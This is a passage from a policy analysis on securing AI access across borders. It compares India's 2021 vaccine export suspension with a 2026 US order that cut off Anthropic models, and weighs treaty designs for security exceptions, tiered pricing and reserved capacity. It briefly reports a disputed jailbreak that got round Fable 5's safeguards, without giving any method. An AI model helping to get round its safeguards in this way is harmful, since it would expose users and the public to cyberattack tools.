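By 25 March, COVAX had received 28 million doses from the Serum Institute. It expected another 40 million in March and up to 50 million in April, so the suspension put up to 90 million doses at risk in the first two months. That would have been enough for 45 million people, and is about a third of the 261 million doses that COVAX had delivered from all suppliers by September. BusinessWorld gives a lower figure of 17.7 million doses received, out of 60.5 million that India had shipped abroad. The difference may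 be doses that COVAX allocated to India.

Fortune (2021) reported that the suspension was still in force in mid-September, when India had fully vaccinated 12.9 per cent of its people. The Serum Institute resumed shipments to COVAX in late November, eight months after they stopped. Within a few months, COVAX had more vaccine than countries wanted.

India had a strong reason to keep the doses. Its hospitals were filling up, and one official said in GZERO Media's *What We're Watching* that "domestic demand will have to take precedence." Few elected governments would have decided otherwise. India had also sent vaccine to more than 70 countries before it stopped, when some richer countries had sent very little. COVAX's mistake was to rely on a contract that depended on the Indian government allowing exports.

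### European and American restrictions

The Serum Institute's chief executive, Adar Poonawalla, pointed out that Europe and the United States were also putting themselves first. From the end of January 2021, companies with EU vaccine contracts needed permission to export from the bloc. In March, Italy used the rule to block 250,000 AstraZeneca doses bound for Australia, and the EU tightened its controls later that month (Fortune, 2021). The scheme exempted COVAX shipments to poorer countries, so it harmed those countries much less than India's export suspension did.

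The United States relied on the Defense Production Act. Christakis explains in *The Anthropic episode* that the law's main power lets the government make companies accept its orders and fill them first. American makers of filters and other factory supplies had to serve American vaccine producers before foreign ones, and Poonawalla complained in April 2021 that this was holding up production in India. A host state could do the same with AI by giving its own agencies priority use of a developer's chips. Foreign customers would keep their accounts, but their requests would slow down or fail whenever capacity ran short.

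The Pandemic Agreement does little to prevent export restrictions. It recognises that emergency trade measures should be targeted, proportionate, transparent and temporary, but it does not ban them or exempt the share of production set aside for WHO. It also affirms each state's right to make its own laws and gives WHO's staff no power to change them. Had the agreement been in force in March 2021, India could have argued that its suspension of vaccine exports was temporary and proportionate, and no one would have had authority under the agreement to rule on that claim.

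### The order of June 2026

In April 2026 the American developer Anthropic gave about 50 organisations early access to Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The programme, Project Glasswing, was meant to let defenders repair important software before attackers had similar tools. On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries could join once they met its security requirements, but the US government intervened ten days later.

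| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Mythos 5 to a few trusted partners and Fable 5, the same model with stronger safeguards, to the public |
| 12 June | The US Commerce Department orders Anthropic to stop foreign nationals using either model; Anthropic disables both for everyone |
| 26 June | The department allows Mythos 5 for a list of American organisations; OpenAI limits its new GPT-5.6 models to selected partners |
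| 30 June | The department lifts the controls on both Anthropic models |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |
| 9 July | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to the public |
| 10 September | News outlets report that the EU's cybersecurity agency has received Mythos 5 |

The order applied to foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including those who worked for Anthropic. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect at once and that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Americans therefore lost access to both models too. Customers could still switch to Anthropic's older, weaker models, which kept running.

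The order did not name Mythos Preview, the version promised to the new Glasswing members, and at least some members kept it, according to Techzine. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) had reported on 1 June that Anthropic planned to give access to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. After the order, Anthropic told ENISA that the access it was expecting was no longer possible. A cautious company that is unsure what an order covers may cut off more access than the order requires.

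### The stated reason

Anthropic said on the day the letter arrived that it cited national security but gave no details. The government had learned that researchers at Amazon had found a "jailbreak", a way of getting round Fable 5's safeguards. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives both sides' accounts. David Sacks, the former White House AI chief, said that the jailbreak made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the jailbreak exposed only a few minor flaws that other public models could also find.

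Anthropic later tested that claim. Several less capable models found the same flaws, and every model it tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one working attack in Amazon's report. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but Christakis cites a New York Times report that some of the officials involved also came to regard the document behind the alarm as misleading. Amazon, however, is a large investor in Anthropic and had little obvious reason to invent a problem, so the concern was probably genuine. Even so, the public evidence does not justify withdrawing the whole model.

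The department's choice of legal tool was also odd. It relied partly on a rule about military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, yet the order also covered Canadians and the French. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the department's published opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 treated remote use of software as outside export law. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* questions whether answering a foreigner's question "releases" a model, since the user never sees its weights or code.

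French politicians from several parties saw the order as proof that Washington could switch off Europe's technology. Christakis argues instead that officials wanted the model withdrawn for everyone and used export law, which applies by nationality, because it was the strongest tool they had ready. He seems right about their motives, but recipients lose access whatever the motive, and a government that can cut off its allies without hostile intent could easily do it again.

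### The terms of restoration

American organisations got Mythos 5 back first. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick attached a list of approved users to his 26 June letter and kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

The department lifted the remaining controls on the condition that Anthropic look for and address security risks, cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Lutnick could reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments. Fable 5 returned with a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also stops harmless programming requests more often.

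Foreign institutions waited longer for Mythos 5. The EU had to negotiate with the White House rather than with Anthropic to regain access, according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026). Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026) reported that ENISA received the model in September. By then Anthropic had a newer version, Mythos 5.1, which the agency still could not access, according to Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI* (2026). The export controls lasted 18 days but ENISA's delay lasted three months, so a treaty clause that measured only the length of the legal restriction would miss most of the delay.

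### GPT-5.6 and the informal request

OpenAI never received a comparable order. It showed GPT-5.6 to the government before launch, and officials asked it to release the model first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with them. OpenAI agreed, but wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that the process should not become permanent because it kept the best tools from users, including "global partners who need them". The Stack, citing Bloomberg, reported that about 20 partners had access at first.

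The public release followed 13 days later, after more government testing. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had given OpenAI a "green light", but a White House official denied that the company needed one and said the timing was entirely OpenAI's decision. If it was, a foreign government could hardly accuse the United States of restricting exports. An access clause would have to cover official requests as well as orders, or require that foreign users receive a model within a set number of days of the first domestic customers. With such a deadline, nobody would have to prove who had asked for the delay.

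### Delivered doses and hosted access

Recipients kept the doses India had shipped before its suspension, whereas the June order left Fable 5's users with only the answers they had saved. India's suspension still did far more harm, because it lasted eight months and there was hardly any other vaccine to buy in early 2021. Most Fable 5 users could move to Anthropic's Opus 4.8 or OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which were nearly as useful for many tasks. The harm from a cut-off depends on how much better the lost model is than the best remaining alternative. Winter-Levy (2026), in *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, calls this gap the "frontier premium" and expects the United States to restrict its best systems more tightly if the gap grows. A later cut-off could therefore do more harm than the one in June.

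### A narrow security exception

No host state would sign a treaty that forced it to keep serving a model it believed attackers were using against power grids, so an access clause needs a security exception. But an exception like the one in TRIPS, which leaves the judgement to the state that invokes it, would excuse almost anything and would easily have covered the June order.

A narrower exception would require the host state to identify a specific danger in a named model and restrict its own users in the same way. The state would also have to choose the least disruptive measure that works, and the restriction would lapse after perhaps 14 days unless an independent panel extended it. Domestic shortage would not count as a reason, since a recipient needs the clause most when supply is short. The exception would therefore not have covered India's export suspension.

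The June order would have met some of these conditions. It named the models, responded to a real jailbreak, and in practice cut off Americans too, at least until 26 June. But it gave no reasons and applied by nationality, which is a poor guide to danger. As Christakis points out, it shut out French and British defenders but did nothing about an American criminal. Less disruptive measures were also available. Requests blocked by Fable 5's filters are passed to Opus 4.8, and the government could have asked Anthropic to send all cybersecurity requests there while the company worked on a fix. Anthropic might have refused, as Sacks says it refused the earlier request.

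The equal-treatment condition would be hardest to apply to models like Mythos 5, which even American companies could use only by invitation. A host state has some reason to trust a domestic bank, which it can inspect, more than a foreign one. The treaty could address this by listing approved public bodies in each member state in advance, so that the host state would have to justify removing a particular body rather than cutting off all foreigners at once.

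### Binding the host state

A contract with Anthropic would not have stopped the Commerce Department, just as a contract with the Serum Institute could not have stopped the Indian government from blocking deliveries. The host state itself has to promise not to block them. Even a partial promise would have helped in 2021. If India had agreed to let a fifth of output be exported, COVAX would have received 12 million of the 60 million doses produced in April. That is only about a quarter of what COVAX was expecting, but it would have covered 6 million health workers and older people and left India with 48 million doses. A government is more likely to keep a partial promise than a promise to export everything its companies have sold.

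For such a promise to work in June 2026, the United States would have had to join the treaty, and it is uncertain that it would. American law would also have had to recognise the treaty, so that a company or customer could ask a court to suspend an order that broke it. A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, but only over the department's powers under American law. The department lifted the controls a week later, so only an emergency hearing would have been fast enough.

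A state may also break its promise and accept the consequences. Winter-Levy advises other countries to secure positions in the AI supply chain that would make Washington reluctant to cut them off. Such a position would strengthen a treaty duty, but few of the countries that most need an access clause have one.

### Notice and review

COVAX learned of India's decision when the shipments failed to arrive. A duty to give 30 days' notice would have allowed health ministries to slow their campaigns and save doses for people waiting for a second one. It might also have let some of the 40 million March doses leave before the suspension began, though it would not have produced more vaccine.

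Notice is riskier with AI. If a model really can help attackers, announcing its withdrawal a month ahead could prompt them to use it before then. The host state should be able to act at once and explain itself soon afterwards, for example by giving its evidence to a confidential panel within two days and getting a decision within ten days. In June this might have ended the restriction about a week earlier, if the panel had agreed with Anthropic. The panel would also have involved someone from outside the department. S&P Global (2026) reported that the department's export chief, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that other agencies had not formally reviewed the order and that no such review was required.

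The panel would need members whom the host state trusted with secret evidence and the recipients trusted to disagree with the host state. Britain's AI Security Institute had already worked with Anthropic to test Fable 5's safeguards before release, so technical experts outside the United States can do this work. But a panel could not force an unwilling government to restore access, so its decision would mainly determine who had to pay.

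### Copies and suppliers in other states

AstraZeneca also made vaccine outside India, and in March 2021 it was preparing first deliveries to 82 countries through COVAX. Some of those deliveries slipped into April, but India could not block them. COVAX would have lost fewer doses if it had ordered more from these factories, or paid for another large one outside India before the emergency. That factory would have had to be in a country unlikely to ban exports in the same month as India, and such a country is hard to find in a pandemic.

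Hosting copies of a model in several countries would probably not have preserved access in June 2026. The US order required a licence for re-exports and for transfers within a foreign country, as well as for exports from the United States. If Anthropic had kept a copy of Fable 5 on servers in Frankfurt, American law would still have applied to it, and the company would have had to turn it off. A copy would have stayed available only if an independent operator had held the weights and the US government had agreed in advance not to apply later orders to it. This arrangement would protect the recipient much better, but it would create another site to defend against theft, and the developer could no longer repair the model quickly.

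Using several suppliers is cheaper and needs no host state's consent. In June, an institution with an account at a second company could have continued working the same evening. The second company should be from another state, even if its model is somewhat weaker, because the US government restrained Anthropic and OpenAI in the same month. A country that relied on both would have lacked the newest models from either. Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was among the models that found the same flaws as Fable 5 in Anthropic's tests. A treaty could pay for recipients to keep such a backup installed and to practise switching to it.

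### Compensation from the host state

Money would have been of little use to COVAX in April 2021 because almost nobody had vaccine to sell, so compensation in doses would have helped more. India could have owed COVAX every missing dose plus 10%, to be delivered from its first output after its own emergency eased. It might then have resumed exports before late November, since the debt would have kept growing while exports were suspended.

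For AI, cash is a better remedy as long as a comparable model is on sale. It would have covered the cost of moving to GPT-5.5 in June and the staff time spent adapting software. Cash could not have made up for what ENISA lost, because the agency had no other way to get Mythos 5, and a flaw left unrepaired for three months may let an attacker in.

The host state should pay rather than the developer, which has no choice but to comply. It should arguably pay, at a lower rate, even when the panel accepts its security reason, much as governments pay owners when they take land for a road. A government with a genuine concern could then cut off access without first proving its case, while one with a weak case would have a reason to restore access quickly. The United States is unlikely to accept unlimited liability, so the treaty would need to cap payments. A fund that host states pay into beforehand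 would be more dependable than a promise to pay after a dispute.

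## Charging for AI access by country income

A host state's promise not to cut off AI access does little for a health ministry that cannot afford the service. Tiered pricing requires less of AI developers than the other arrangements borrowed from medicine, because they would keep their models and only have to charge some countries less.

Dennis and colleagues, writing for the Centre for the Governance of AI, examined this idea using prices from January 2025. People then needed a ChatGPT Plus subscription to use OpenAI's o1 model, and it cost $20 a month everywhere. That is $240 a year, at least a fifth of average income in low-income countries, where income per person was $1,145 or less. Netflix, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business already charged different prices in different countries because it was profitable, but no leading AI developer had adopted a sliding scale based on local incomes.

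Dennis and colleagues doubted that developers would cut prices much in poorer countries. Some developers were losing money and may already have been selling cheaply to attract users. Higher prices in rich countries could pay for lower ones elsewhere, but it was unclear whether this would work. Users in rich countries might also get the lower prices through a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a computer appear to be in another country.

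Governments could subsidise access instead, but they would have to spend the money on users abroad. The US Export-Import Bank already finances foreign purchases of American AI, but it approved less than $8 million for such purchases between January 2020 and September 2023.

### What developers charged in late 2026

OpenAI has since started to vary its prices by country. It launched a cheaper subscription, ChatGPT Go, in India in August 2025 and then extended it to 170 more countries, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Go, now available worldwide* (2026). Go costs $8 a month in the United States. Prokerala's *ChatGPT to run ads in India for users of Free, Go tiers* reports an Indian price of ₹399, which is roughly half as much. The discount is small compared with the income gap, since average income in India is about a thirtieth of the American level.

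The poorest countries may get no discount. OpenAI bills website subscribers in 67 currencies and warns that local prices may differ from the converted American price. The list includes hardly any low-income countries' currencies, so a subscriber in Malawi, for example, pays in dollars. At the American price, a year of ChatGPT Go would take more than 8 per cent of an annual income of $1,145.

Charging in local currency does not necessarily make a product cheaper. Anthropic began charging Indian customers in rupees in 2026, and Open Magazine's *Claude AI Gets India Pricing In Rupees* lists the Claude Pro plan at ₹2,033 a month before tax, which is roughly what Americans pay.

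Some of the lowest prices in India were temporary. From November 2025, OpenAI gave users there a free year of ChatGPT Go, which then renews at ₹399 a month unless they cancel, according to Business Today's *ChatGPT Go, Gemini Pro, Perplexity Pro* (2026). Kanchwala's *ChatGPT Go India Users Get Three Months For Just ₹99* reports that some subscribers who tried to cancel were offered three months at ₹99 a month. The offer could appear after they complained about the price and named Google's Gemini as their alternative. OpenAI can thus look for its most price-sensitive customers one at a time, which a drug company selling through pharmacies cannot easily do.

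Governments have received larger discounts, but mostly in rich places. Malta agreed a deal with OpenAI in May 2026 that gives its citizens and residents a free year of ChatGPT Plus once they complete an AI course, according to The Next Web's *Malta just became the first country to give every citizen free ChatGPT* (2026). *OneGov IT*, a price list from the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for the US government, listed ChatGPT for federal agencies at $1 per agency, Claude at $1 per user and Gemini at $0.47 per agency. The ChatGPT and Claude offers have ended, and GSA now lists 50 per cent off ChatGPT usage until December 2028 and 40 per cent off Claude until January 2029. On 4 December 2026, OpenAI's *Expanding AI access for California’s public servants* announced the same 50 per cent discount for California's state and local agencies.

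Bargaining power seems to explain these deals better than income does, as it did for HIV medicines in Brazil and Honduras. Developers may also have expected agencies that started at $1 to remain paying customers. Wilkinson (2026), in *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*, describes federal agencies struggling with their dependence on promotional prices. A small country whose hospitals relied on such an offer would have less power than those agencies to negotiate its renewal, so an access clause should set how long a price lasts.

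### Which models the cheap plans include

OpenAI's cheapest plan does not include its best models. In September 2026, the company's most capable public model was GPT-6 Astra. The table shows what each plan offered that autumn, based on OpenAI's *What is ChatGPT Go?* and Notebookcheck's account of the Astra limits.

| Plan | American price per month | Access to stronger models |
|---|---|---|
| Go | $8 | GPT-5.6 Luna for reasoning; no GPT-5.6 Sol |
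| Plus | $20 | A limited amount of Astra in OpenAI's work and coding tools |
| Pro, lower tier | $100 | Astra in ordinary chat too, up to 50 messages a week |
| Pro, higher tier | $200 | The same, up to 200 messages a week |

Luna was the cheapest of the three GPT-5.6 models, and Sol was the most capable. OpenAI could therefore satisfy a clause promising affordable "access to ChatGPT" with a plan that left out even the previous generation's best model. Such a plan would be enough for many pupils and small businesses, since Go allows unlimited everyday text chats, but it would be much less useful to a bank's security team.

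Advertising helps pay for the cheap plans. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would show advertisements to adults in India on the free and Go plans. Advertising may raise less money in the poorest countries, because advertisers usually pay less to reach people who have little to spend.

Software companies in poor countries need API access but seem to get no local pricing. OpenAI sells API credits only in US dollars. *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa* (Munga, 2026) reports that affordability is one reason many African developers choose open-weight models.

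### Do AI developers meet the conditions for tiered pricing?

A seller can charge by country only if it has market power, can separate its markets and can limit diversion. AI developers have some market power, mainly over their best models. In August 2026 Anthropic charged $50 per million output tokens for Claude Fable 5 while OpenAI charged $20 for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI cuts developer pricing for GPT-5.6 Sol model by more than 20%* (2026). Anthropic could hardly have kept charging two and a half times as much if customers had thought the models interchangeable. But this power is limited, since OpenAI had just cut Sol's price as competition from Anthropic and Chinese developers grew.

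Developers can separate national markets in several ways. OpenAI accepts local payment systems that foreigners cannot easily use, such as UPI in India, Pix in Brazil and GCash in the Philippines. Malta's scheme requires a government eID account to enrol (Quartz, 2026). It also covers Maltese citizens abroad, whom a location check would exclude. Separation is easier still when a government buys the accounts, because the developer knows which ministry it is dealing with and can send it one bill.

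Diversion is harder to prevent, and the three main routes need different controls.

A VPN hides a user's location but does not supply a local bank account, so developers can combine location checks with payment checks. OpenAI already uses both to enforce its list of supported countries. *ChatGPT and API services in unsupported countries and territories* warns that people who use the service from elsewhere may lose their accounts, and that OpenAI will block those who pay from elsewhere. The same checks could stop people in richer countries from getting a lower price meant for poorer ones. But they would also deny that price to honest users, such as a Kenyan student in London, a refugee without a local bank account, or someone who uses a VPN to avoid government surveillance.

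Resold accounts would pass those checks, because a local person opens the account and then sells the login abroad. Developers can limit how many devices use an account at once and how much work the account can do, but these limits inconvenience families and small offices that share a computer. An identity check would stop one person from opening a hundred accounts, but it would shut out people who have no official documents.

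API access is more attractive to resellers, since one account can relay requests from thousands of foreign customers. The developer might struggle to tell a reseller from a successful local start-up. It could limit its losses by capping discounted use and charging full price above the cap. A Nigerian company that won customers in Europe would then pay more as it grew, which seems fair if the change is gradual.

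Remote work is the hardest case for country-based discounts. An eligible programmer in Nairobi may use discounted AI to write software for a client in New York, and part of the saving may go to the client. Location and identity checks can't detect this, and asking people who they work for would be intrusive. A treaty should probably allow it for individuals, because the work brings income to Kenya. But a foreign firm could also hire one local contractor just to pass its work to AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision. A cap on each person's discounted use would make that less worthwhile.

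The temptation to cheat grows with the price gap. Someone who buys Go at the Indian price saves about $4 a month. If a long agent task cost $50 in a rich country and $13.33 in a poor one, a rich-country firm that paid the lower price for 1,000 tasks a month would save nearly $37,000. Developers would therefore need much stricter controls on discounted agents than on discounted chat.

A developer could discourage the resale of discounted access by using rebates, as drug companies do. It would charge a ministry the full price and refund the discount after checking how the access was used. A reseller would have to pay the full price first and could lose the refund. Honest ministries would also have to pay the full price first, so rebates would suit short billing periods and customers with enough cash to wait for the refund.

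### Running costs set a floor

The pricing rule that explains discounts on medicines also shows why some AI use will stay expensive. Where the price sensitivity is 4, a profit-maximising seller charges a third more than its running cost, so the pack of medicine that costs $1 to supply sells for $1.33, and an agent task that costs $10 to run sells for $13.33. Even if the seller gave up its whole margin, the price of the task would still be $10 without a subsidy.

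In a rich market with a price sensitivity of 1.25, the same task would cost $50. The poor country gets a 73 per cent discount in both cases, but its price of $13.33 is more than four days' income for someone who earns $1,145 a year.

Running costs are mostly secret, but prices give a rough idea of how much they vary between uses. The table applies August 2026 API prices, from Business Standard and TechSpot's *OpenAI reaches one billion active users as it cuts GPT-5.6 prices*, to two imaginary jobs. One is a short chat in which the model reads 1,000 tokens and writes 500. The other is a long task in which it reads 2 million tokens over many steps and writes 200,000.

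| Model | Price per million tokens, input / output | Short chat | Long task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $0.20 / $1.20 | $0.0008 | $0.64 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | $2 / $12 | $0.008 | $6.40 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $4 / $20 | $0.014 | $12 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $5 / $25 | $0.018 | $15 |
| Claude Fable 5 | $10 / $50 | $0.035 | $30 |

The short chat costs less than 4 cents even on the most expensive model. The long task costs hundreds of times as much on every model. Real bills would differ, because models need different numbers of tokens for the same job. According to OpenAI's price list, a setting that makes a model reason for longer can also raise the total without changing the price per token.

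OpenAI's price cuts in 2026 helped users of small models most. On 30 July it cut Luna's price by 80 per cent and Terra's by 20 per cent, but left Sol's unchanged. Three weeks later it cut Sol's input price by 20 per cent and its output price by a third, initially for three months.

OpenAI attributed the July price cuts to greater efficiency. It had used Sol to rewrite some of the code that runs on its chips, which helped lower serving costs by 20 per cent, and another change made token generation more than 15 per cent more efficient. These improvements are too small to explain an 80 per cent cut. Luna may have had a large mark-up before, or OpenAI may have accepted a thinner margin to win customers. A treaty price fixed in June would have been badly out of date by August.

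Usage limits are further evidence that running costs matter. OpenAI lets Go subscribers exchange unlimited ordinary text messages but limits customers who pay $100 a month to 50 chat messages a week with Astra. It would have little reason to set this limit if its costs did not rise with use, although limits also help it share out scarce chips. TechSpot notes that heavy use can make flat-rate subscriptions unprofitable.

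The US government's deals also moved from flat fees to charging agencies for each token, with no minimum order. Wilkinson reports that a few heavy users can account for much of the bill and that analysts find the total hard to predict. A poor country's health ministry would find it even harder to pay an unexpectedly high bill. An access clause that discounts tokens should therefore also let the ministry set a spending limit, and should require the developer to warn the ministry before it reaches the limit.

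### Three ways to write the price into a treaty

A treaty could tie the price to income per head, cap it at audited cost plus a margin, or guarantee recipients the lowest price any customer pays. The table applies each design to an agent task that costs $10 to run and sells for $50 in the host state, where one large customer pays $25. In this example, average income is $80,000 in the host state and $1,145 in the recipient country.

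| Design | Price to the recipient | What somebody has to check |
|---|---|---|
| Tied to income per head | $0.72, or $10 if the price cannot fall below running cost | The price that customers in the host state really pay |
| Cost plus 15 per cent | $11.50 | The developer's running costs |
| Lowest price to any customer | $25 | Every discount the developer gives |

#### A price tied to income

The income formula multiplies the host state's price by the ratio of the buying country's income to the host's. Governments already publish the income figures it needs. Because the scale is continuous, a country's price doesn't jump when it moves into a higher income group. The formula would also limit the bargaining that left some middle-income countries paying more for medicines than richer ones.

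Under the formula, the $20 subscription would cost 29 cents a month in the poorer country. If an average subscriber there cost $3 a month to serve, the developer would lose $2.71 a month on each one and would probably want to leave the market. The clause would need either a fund to cover the loss or a minimum price. A minimum equal to running cost would require an audit, while a fixed fraction of the host state's price would be simpler but less accurate.

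Developers could also weaken an income formula by inflating the list price and giving most customers at home a discount. This could be hard to spot. OpenAI gives American agencies 50 per cent off, for example, but Bot Mutiny's *GSA OneGov Agreement With OpenAI* (2026) points out that the public documents do not give the price before the discount. Basing the formula on the average price customers pay would be safer. The clause would also have to cover the best model on general sale in the host state, or the developer could apply the formula only to a lesser product such as Go.

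#### A ceiling based on audited cost

A cost-plus ceiling is fairer to the developer because it never has to sell at a loss. The ceiling would also have reduced the $13.33 price in the earlier example by almost $2. But running cost is hard to define when the same chips also train new models, serve other customers and sit idle at night. Auditors would have to decide how much of the chips' purchase price to assign to each answer, and developers would want to keep the details of their costs from rivals.

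A percentage margin also gives the developer a reason to report savings late. If better software cut the cost of the task from $10 to $8, the ceiling would fall from $11.50 to $9.20 and the developer's margin from $1.50 to $1.20. Auditors could let the developer keep part of any saving for a few months, then reset the ceiling.

The cost-plus ceiling might have no effect on products that developers already sell cheaply. OpenAI lost $21 billion in 2025 on revenue of about $13 billion, according to TechSpot. Those losses include research and training, so they do not prove that OpenAI charges less for answers than they cost to run. But if it does charge less than that on some plans, the ceiling would be higher than the existing price.

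#### The lowest price given to any customer

A lowest-price guarantee needs no formula and gives each recipient the best price anyone else negotiates, but it would discourage developers from offering low prices. Early in 2026, such a guarantee would have let every health ministry in the treaty demand Gemini for $0.47, the price of Google's American offer. Google would more likely have withdrawn that offer than extended it to the world. A developer willing to sell to Malawi at cost might decide not to if it had to offer India the same price.

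A lowest-price guarantee does more damage when a rich buyer has it. Suppose a developer sells 100 million units of AI use a year to American agencies at $5 each, and a unit costs $1 to provide. Kenya wants to buy 10 million units at $1.33, which would earn the developer $3.3 million. But if the American contract has the guarantee, the developer would also have to charge the agencies $1.33, and would lose $367 million. It would refuse a sale that would otherwise benefit both sides.

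Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI's agreement with the US General Services Administration (GSA) includes "most-favored pricing protections". Their scope is unclear, and they may compare GSA only with similar government customers. If they cover all customers, they could already make OpenAI reluctant to offer a poorer country a larger discount than GSA receives before the end of 2028. Medicaid's best-price rule similarly discouraged larger drug discounts in the United States.

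An access clause could prevent this by requiring host states to exempt sales to poorer countries from any lowest-price guarantee in their own contracts. The American government would lose little from the exemption, since it would still get the best price offered to comparable buyers.

The income formula matches what poor countries can pay better than the other two designs do, but it would need a subsidy to cover costly agent tasks. In the $10 example, covering the gap for a million tasks would cost donors about $9 million. That is more than the Export-Import Bank's AI financing over almost four years, but a modest fund could afford it.

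## Reserving a share of AI capacity

A low price does not help a health ministry if the developer has no capacity left to sell. A treaty could therefore reserve part of each developer's capacity for the treaty's parties, as Article 12 of the Pandemic Agreement would reserve 20 per cent of pandemic products for WHO. But AI has no unit as easy to count as a vaccine dose, so drafters would have to define the capacity that the percentage applies to.

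### The capacity shortage of 2026

In September 2026 OpenAI had more customers for its new Astra model than it could serve. It had first offered Astra to only a handful of businesses, to give itself time to add computing power. On 10 September, soon after opening the model to paying users, it paused new sign-ups for its $200 ChatGPT plan. Osmonbekov (2026), in *OpenAI has paused its $200 ChatGPT sign-ups*, reports that this plan allowed 20 times the use of the $20 plan and put the most strain on the company's systems.

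OpenAI then raised the price of heavy use. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘A new renaissance of creativity’* that from 30 October the $200 plan would include half as much use of OpenAI's work and coding tools, and a new $500 plan would offer the fastest service. Albergotti (2026) also sees the new prices as evidence of a shortage in *OpenAI’s new pricing tiers highlight compute bottleneck*.

The shortage came even though OpenAI's available computing power rose from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to about 1.9 in 2025. The company has since announced plans with three chip suppliers for at least 26 gigawatts more. If the new chips arrive faster than demand grows, there could be a glut, and reserving a share would then cost developers very little. A developer that expects plenty of spare chips has less reason to refuse such a clause, so recipients may do better to negotiate before the next shortage.

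OpenAI's pause did not affect existing subscribers to the $200 plan. That was reasonable, since they had already paid, but newcomers bore the whole shortage, and hospitals and ministries in poorer countries would often be newcomers.

### Tokens, chip-hours, throughput or credits

A treaty could measure the reserved share in tokens, chip-hours, guaranteed throughput or money credits. The table applies each unit to an imaginary developer that has 100,000 chips serving customers. The developer processes 1 billion tokens a minute at its busiest and 600 million on average, and sells $5 million of AI use a day.

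| Unit | What 20 per cent comes to | Who can check it | How the developer could give less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens processed | 173 billion a day | Auditors, from billing records | Use an older or smaller model, mostly at night |
| Chip-hours | 480,000 a day | Auditors, from data centre logs and electricity use | Assign its oldest chips, or move chips to training |
| Throughput at peak | 200 million tokens a minute, at any time | Recipients, by timing test requests | Shorten the model's reasoning, or run a compressed copy |
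| Money credits | $1 million a day | Recipients, from their accounts | Raise its list prices |

Tokens are the obvious unit for measuring the reserved share because developers already count them for billing, but a token from a weak model counts the same as one from a strong model. At August 2026 prices, OpenAI could deliver the same number of output tokens from its small Luna model instead of Sol and cut their value by 94 per cent. Text in many African and Asian languages also breaks into more tokens than the same text in English, so a clinic working in Burmese would get fewer answers from the same allowance.

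A chip-hour is an hour's use of one AI chip. Some planners already use this unit. Digital Watch's *Building Public Interest AI Catalytic Funding for Equitable Compute Access* covers a panel where one presentation gave needs in chip-hours. If the reserved share were set in chip-hours, recipients would benefit automatically when the developer improved its software, because the same chips would produce more answers. An auditor could also check the developer's figures against its electricity bills.

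If the share is measured in chip-hours, a developer can reduce what it owes by moving chips from serving customers to training new models. If the imaginary developer moved 40,000 of its chips to training, it would owe recipients the use of 12,000 chips instead of 20,000. The treaty could prevent a sudden drop by basing the share on the highest number of chips that served customers in the previous three months.

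Drafters could instead count every chip the developer has, including those used for training. A fifth of OpenAI's computing power in 2025 would have been 0.38 gigawatts, almost twice what the whole company had two years earlier. Developers would strongly oppose this, and Dennis and colleagues also warn that taking resources from leading developers could delay advances that would have reached poorer countries anyway. Asking for a share of only the capacity that serves customers is more realistic.

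Guaranteed throughput is a promise to process a set number of tokens per minute whenever the recipient asks, even at the busiest hour. Developers already set limits in tokens per minute. Dennis and colleagues note that in January 2025 Google offered free API use of Gemini 1.5 Pro up to 32,000 tokens a minute and 50 requests a day. With requests of 2,000 tokens each, a user working at the full rate would have reached the daily limit in just over three minutes. An access clause would therefore have to rule out any other limit that stops the recipient from using the guaranteed rate.

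Recipients can measure throughput themselves by sending requests throughout the day and timing the answers. These tests should look like ordinary work, because the developer might otherwise recognise them and serve them first. The developer could also meet the promised speed by making the model reason less, or by running a compressed copy that needs less chip time but makes more mistakes. To catch this, recipients could give the same problems to their own service and to an ordinary paid account in the host state, then compare the results.

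Money credits are the easiest to administer, and they let each recipient choose between a few expensive tasks and many cheap ones. But the developer sets the prices, and the amount of AI a dollar buys varies greatly with the type of plan. *Anthropic Subscriptions Offer 5x+ More Value Than OpenAI* (Megalaa, Kan and Patel, 2026) describes subscriptions as heavily subsidised. The authors' firm, SemiAnalysis, had found in June that a subscriber on a $200 Claude plan could use $8,000 worth of tokens. At that rate, $1 million would buy 5,000 subscriptions, which recipients could use for up to $40 million worth of tokens.

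Credits also don't guarantee access when capacity is short. During OpenAI's September pause, a new customer with $200 could not buy the plan. The main promise is best stated in throughput at peak demand, with chip-hours as a check on how much capacity the developer has. Credits would still be useful for routine work when chips are plentiful.

### Why the share has to arrive in real time

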